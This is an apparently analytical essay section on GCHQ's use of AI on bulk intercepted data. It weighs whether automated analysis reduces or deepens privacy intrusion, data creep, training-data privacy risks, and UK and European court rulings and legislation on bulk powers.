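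GCHQ has since become more willing to confirm that it uses AI. The foreword to CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) describes AI as "not new to GCHQ". On 27 May 2026 Keast-Butler gave GCHQ's first annual lecture, which ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) carried in full. She said GCHQ was embedding the most advanced AI deeper into its operations to enhance algorithms, translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks". This was more open than what GCHQ wrote in 2021, which was mostly about what AI "could" do. She also mentioned new partnerships with leading AI laboratories but did not name them.

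Keast-Butler gave few details of the planned AI system for national cyber defence, and The Stack had received no reply to its questions when it published *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense*. According to The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026), AI agents would detect and flag threats to critical infrastructure and major companies, and GCHQ hoped to have the system running within five years.

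In her lecture, she promised that GCHQ would use AI "responsibly and ethically", but did not mention the 2021 paper, IPCO or the AI Ethical Code of Practice. The lecture also covered Russia, quantum computing and space, which left little room for a long account of oversight, but she could have included a sentence on it.

It is unclear whether GCHQ ever finished or published the code. Keeping it private would break no promise, but it would be a loss, because the code's standards for developers might show when the agency considers explainable AI "appropriate". GCHQ could publish such standards without exposing a target or a method. The Technology Advisory Panel's public questions address many of the same issues.

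## Does AI analysis of bulk data reduce the intrusion on privacy or deepen it?

An inspector has to decide what counts as intrusion before weighing an AI system's intrusion against its benefits. In its 2021 paper, GCHQ mentions both the fear that AI will deepen intrusion on privacy and the hope that AI will reduce it, but does not choose between them.

GCHQ also says very little about bulk powers. The phrase appears once in the body of the paper, in the title of the government's 2016 *Operational Case for Bulk Powers*. GCHQ promises to assess necessity and proportionality before it runs AI on "operational datasets", but a reader could finish the paper without realising how many ordinary people those datasets may include.

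Parliament had already approved the bulk powers, so GCHQ had some reason not to argue for them again. But the RUSI study that GCHQ commissioned, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), points out that the existing authorisation processes concentrate on collecting data rather than analysing it later. With better software, the agency can learn more from data it already holds.

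### The case that machines intrude less

Babuta and colleagues give two reasons why AI might protect privacy. If software sorts the material first, analysts have to look at less personal data. And if it picks out targets more precisely, analysts will intrude on fewer bystanders.

The argument predates the current interest in AI. A 2014 article from Policy@Manchester, published the year after Snowden's disclosures, compared the agencies' computers with those of banks, which check everyone's transactions for fraud. "Computers are not conscious", it argued, so people should not worry about an algorithm examining their finances, because a human looks only when something seems wrong. The comparison is helpful but limited, because people choose their banks, and a bank that suspects fraud will often ring the customer, who can explain the payment.

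David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and the political scientist Mark Phythian gave a more careful version in their 2018 book *Principled Spying*. Blanchard and Taddeo quote their distinction between potential and actual intrusion. Omand and Phythian call the intrusion potential, and the possible harm to the individual "negligible", if a computer intercepts, stores and filters out an innocent person's messages without that person or any analyst ever knowing. In their view, how far the method respects privacy depends on how well the algorithms discard irrelevant material and select the rest.

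The distinction between automated scanning and human reading is somewhat intuitive, since most people would rather have a spam filter scan their email than have a stranger read it. But in Omand and Phythian's argument, privacy depends on the filter's accuracy, and GCHQ doesn't publish its filters' error rates.

### The case that they intrude as much, or more

David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, took a different view of the law in his 2016 review of bulk powers. Blanchard and Taddeo quote his statement that the state interferes with material "when it is collected, stored, and filtered even without human intervention", as well as when someone reads it. An interference is not automatically unlawful, but the state has to justify it, even when a computer does the analyst's work.

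The government has accepted part of this. Babuta and colleagues describe a 2019 High Court case in which the campaign group Liberty challenged the bulk powers in the Investigatory Powers Act. Both sides agreed that obtaining and keeping data interferes with private life, but they disagreed about how much weight to give the early, automated stages. The government argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until the agency selected the data for examination, a position Liberty called "dangerous and artificial". The court rejected Liberty's challenge.

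Privacy campaigners give those stages a lot of weight. Wendy Grossman, a technology journalist, heard Omand debate surveillance at Chatham House, a London policy institute, and then argued in *Automate and chill* that storing and scanning people's intimate communications invades their privacy even if no human sees them. The full title of Privacy International's *Computers vs Humans* states that there is "no difference" between who, or what, looks at the data. Privacy International also complained that agencies sift huge amounts of communications data "with no meaningful proportionality".

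Human and automated analysis seem to intrude on privacy in different ways. An analyst might recognise a neighbour, gossip or become curious, and a filter won't. But a machine can also intrude in ways a person can't. Babuta and colleagues quote Kniep's argument that if automatic collection and storage already violate privacy, then algorithmic analysis that goes beyond a simple keyword search must do so even more. A keyword search finds words that somebody wrote, whereas a machine learning system could infer from the timing of someone's calls and journeys that they are ill or having an affair.

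Blanchard and Taddeo reject Omand and Phythian's word "negligible" for two reasons. First, surveillance can harm a marginalised group, or the institutions that uphold justice, even when it does little to any one person. Second, the harm a large collection of data may cause does not depend on whether the people in it know about it. The second point is convincing, because a person wrongly flagged by a faulty system is no better off for not knowing it. But once an analyst investigates that person, Omand and Phythian would also call the intrusion actual, so the example doesn't entirely refute them.

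An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides reach opposite answers. Suppose GCHQ uses a keyword filter to scan 2 million messages and passes 20,000 to analysts. It then replaces the filter with an AI system that can handle far more material, which scans 10 million messages and passes on 10,000.

| What is counted | Keyword filter | AI system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages an analyst reads | 20,000 | 10,000 | Halved |
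| Messages software scans | 2 million | 10 million | Five times as many |

Omand and Phythian would mostly count the messages analysts read (the first row), and Privacy International would count the messages software scans (the second). An honest assessment of the system could include both. The drop in messages read also depends on GCHQ using the AI to save its analysts' time. If GCHQ kept them as busy as before, they would still read 20,000 messages, and the only change would be the extra 8 million that the software scanned.

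In a study that GCHQ paid for, Babuta and colleagues write that AI could lead an agency to process material that it previously lacked the technology or staff to examine, and that assessments of proportionality would have to take this into account. They conclude that nobody should assume automated processing is inherently less intrusive than human review.

Babuta and colleagues also discuss a "cumulative intrusion risk", as when one system identifies a person's voice, another tracks their phone and a third maps their circle of friends. Anderson had earlier compared intrusions on privacy to environmental damage, which may be hard to detect in each instance but severe in total. GCHQ names this risk in the 2021 paper but describes its assessments as "case-by-case", the method most likely to miss it. Babuta and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the combined effect of their systems.

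### Does AI make agencies collect more?

The argument so far has mostly been about data an agency already has, but Blanchard and Taddeo think the greater danger is that AI will drive agencies to collect more, which they call "data creep". They reached this view by reviewing published work on the ethics of AI in intelligence and related fields. They identified the main themes from 87 texts found through Google Scholar and Scopus, and added policy documents and other material. The UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research.

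A review of this kind is useful for identifying arguments, but it can't measure how often the feared harms happen. Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge that agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret. Much of the literature concerns the United States, and because so little had been written about AI in intelligence analysis, they drew on work about data collection and predictive policing.

They argue that AI leads to data creep because it needs a lot of data to work well, so an agency that relies on it will want more data, of more types and from more sources. They cite what two American writers, Weinbaum and Shanahan, called an "ironic dilemma", in which agencies have too much data for humans to search, yet not enough accessible data to produce and check useful intelligence. An agency that already collects a great deal could therefore decide it needs still more.

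To support this, Blanchard and Taddeo quote GCHQ's statement in the 2021 paper that AI does not work well on broad, ambiguous problems, "particularly if there is inadequate data" to learn from. The statement comes from a passage about the limits of AI, where GCHQ also advises great caution in using it to analyse individual behaviour. It is evidence that AI needs data, but not that GCHQ intends to gather more. GCHQ's statement in the same chapter that deep learning techniques are "notorious for needing lots of labelled data" would have been better evidence of the need for data, but it doesn't prove an intention to gather more either.

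Data creep was a plausible prediction, and others had made it too. When the RUSI study appeared, the BBC's *UK spies will need artificial intelligence* reported privacy advocates' fear that AI would require far more data from ordinary people. In the same article, Babuta warned against stifling innovation by becoming "overly-focused on hypothetical worst-case outcomes". The agencies' requests in 2023 showed that at least part of the prediction was realistic.

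Blanchard and Taddeo also report an argument by the researcher Kathleen McKendrick that using AI to predict terrorism would fail the legal tests. Most of the data needed to find reliable patterns would come from people of no interest to the agencies, which in her view makes the method "inherently disproportionate". Applied strictly, her argument would rule out nearly all analysis of bulk data. British and European courts have not gone that far, and neither do Blanchard and Taddeo. They recommend that agencies judge which data is relevant to a particular purpose before collecting it, and choose the least intrusive type of data that would work equally well. This rule is stricter than anything in GCHQ's paper, and it would be difficult to apply to bulk collection because agencies often gather the data before they know whether it is relevant.

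Training creates a further privacy problem, which GCHQ mentions but does not explore. It says that training data is in a sense "baked in" to the finished model, and Babuta and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a model uses it to estimate the data that trained it. In a membership inference attack, they find out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Some legal scholars conclude that a vulnerable model should count as personal data, while others argue that it contains only numerical patterns. Babuta and colleagues think such attacks are less likely against an agency's models, which run in secure surroundings. Even so, if GCHQ deletes a dataset but keeps a model trained on it, the agency may still hold information about the people in that dataset. GCHQ promises to record a plan for each system's whole life but does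 not explain how it would deal with this problem.

### The campaigners and the courts

Neither Privacy International nor Big Brother Watch appears to have published a response to the 2021 paper. Both had spent years challenging bulk surveillance in court. Big Brother Watch's work on AI in government has dealt mostly with police facial recognition and algorithms in the welfare system.

In 2015, Privacy International complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal about the agencies' use of bulk communications data and bulk personal datasets, which are large sets of personal records, mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The tribunal ruled in October 2016 that the agencies had breached the right to privacy for years, because the public did not know about these powers or the rules that governed them. It found that their use became lawful after the government acknowledged the powers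 in 2015. In 2020, in the same litigation, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state could not require telecoms companies to hand over traffic and location data indiscriminately to its security agencies.

Campaigners also disputed the evidence for bulk powers. Big Brother Watch's *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) summarised Anderson's finding of a "proven operational case" for three of the four powers he examined, and a distinct but unproven case for the fourth, bulk hacking. GCHQ had told him, for example, that 95% of the cyber-attacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016 were discovered only through communications data from bulk interception. Anderson's only recommendation was to create a panel of technical experts, which led to the Technology Advisory Panel that now advises IPCO on AI.

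Liberty (2021) objected that Anderson had found the powers useful without testing whether they were necessary. It also pointed out that his team needed security clearance, which largely limited the choice of reviewers to people with current or recent ties to the state. The first objection is to the task the government set. When Anderson presented his *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, he stressed that he had examined only the operational case, including whether other methods could have been as effective. GCHQ's paper cites the government's operational case and welcomes Anderson's reviews. Those documents show that bulk data is useful, but Anderson did not assess how much AI would add to the intrusion.

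The most important ruling came on 25 May 2021, three months after GCHQ published its paper. In *Big Brother Watch v UK*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided a case that Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, Liberty and others had brought after Snowden's disclosures. It allowed bulk interception in principle, accepting that states have wide discretion to decide they need it. But the judges found that Britain's system had violated the right to privacy, and they identified three faults:

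- A government minister, rather than someone independent of the government, authorised the warrants.
- Applications for warrants did not describe the categories of search terms that would determine which messages analysts might examine.
- Analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior internal authorisation.

The court also found that the system violated the right to free expression because it gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material. It found nothing unlawful in how Britain received intercepted material from foreign agencies.

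The ruling concerned the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which the Investigatory Powers Act had already replaced. The newer law deals with the first fault by requiring a Judicial Commissioner to approve warrants. The judgment therefore does not show that GCHQ was breaking the law in 2021, and it was not about AI.

The court's ruling offers the best available answer to the dispute over machine intrusion. The judges treated bulk interception as interfering with privacy at every stage, and increasingly so as it goes on. In their view, intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly significant interference. Applying search terms to the rest is more serious, and safeguards are needed most when an analyst examines a person's messages. In the invented example, both rows of the table would count as interference, but one message that an analyst reads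 would be more serious than one that the software scans and discards. The court did not say how much more serious. It also did not have to consider software that draws its own conclusions about people before any analyst is involved, which blurs the line between the middle stages and the last.

### Lighter rules for some datasets

In 2023 the UK intelligence agencies asked for changes to the law, partly so that they could train AI more easily. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, an agency needed a warrant approved by a minister and a Judicial Commissioner to keep a bulk personal dataset, and had to renew the warrant every six months. The same requirements applied to confidential data and to data that anyone could download. The agencies argued that this was too burdensome for public datasets, which companies and universities used freely to develop models.

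Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, reviewed the act for the government and published his report that June. He supported lighter rules for datasets in which people have a low or no expectation of privacy, but Judicial Commissioners would still approve the categories that qualified.

Parliament largely adopted this in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. The head of an agency, or an official acting for them, can now authorise the agency to keep such a dataset. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision unless a commissioner has already approved the dataset's category. To decide whether the expectation of privacy is low, the agency considers factors such as the nature of the data, whether the people concerned made it public, and how widely known it is. The older safeguards still apply to more sensitive datasets, though a warrant now lasts twelve months.

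Campaigners, including Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and Liberty, objected that the new test was vague and could cover material that people still regard as private, such as social media posts or images of their faces. Someone who posts a photograph publicly has not obviously agreed to let an intelligence agency keep it and train software on it. The government replied that it had in mind material such as news articles and academic papers, that the agencies were at a disadvantage to private companies, and that independent oversight would continue.

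The government's examples are reassuring, but the act does not limit the agencies to them. The test also concerns people's expectations about a single dataset, although Babuta and colleagues warned that much of the intrusion may come from combining sources. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the case of John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner whose attendance at demonstrations the police had recorded. It accepted that systematically collecting and storing even public information about someone interferes with their private life, but thought the police were justified. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed that they were justified and ruled in Catt's favour in 2019.

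The agencies' request also bears on the argument about data creep. Blanchard and Taddeo had wanted agencies to collect data for its value to a particular intelligence purpose, not to improve AI, but the agencies gave training as one of their reasons for wanting these datasets. The data was mostly public, so this is a milder form of what Blanchard and Taddeo feared, and it does not show that GCHQ has intercepted more private messages to train its models. Outsiders would find it hard to learn whether it had. The 2024 act requires ministers to report each year on the approved categories of low-privacy dataset, but to the Intelligence and Security Committee rather than to the public.
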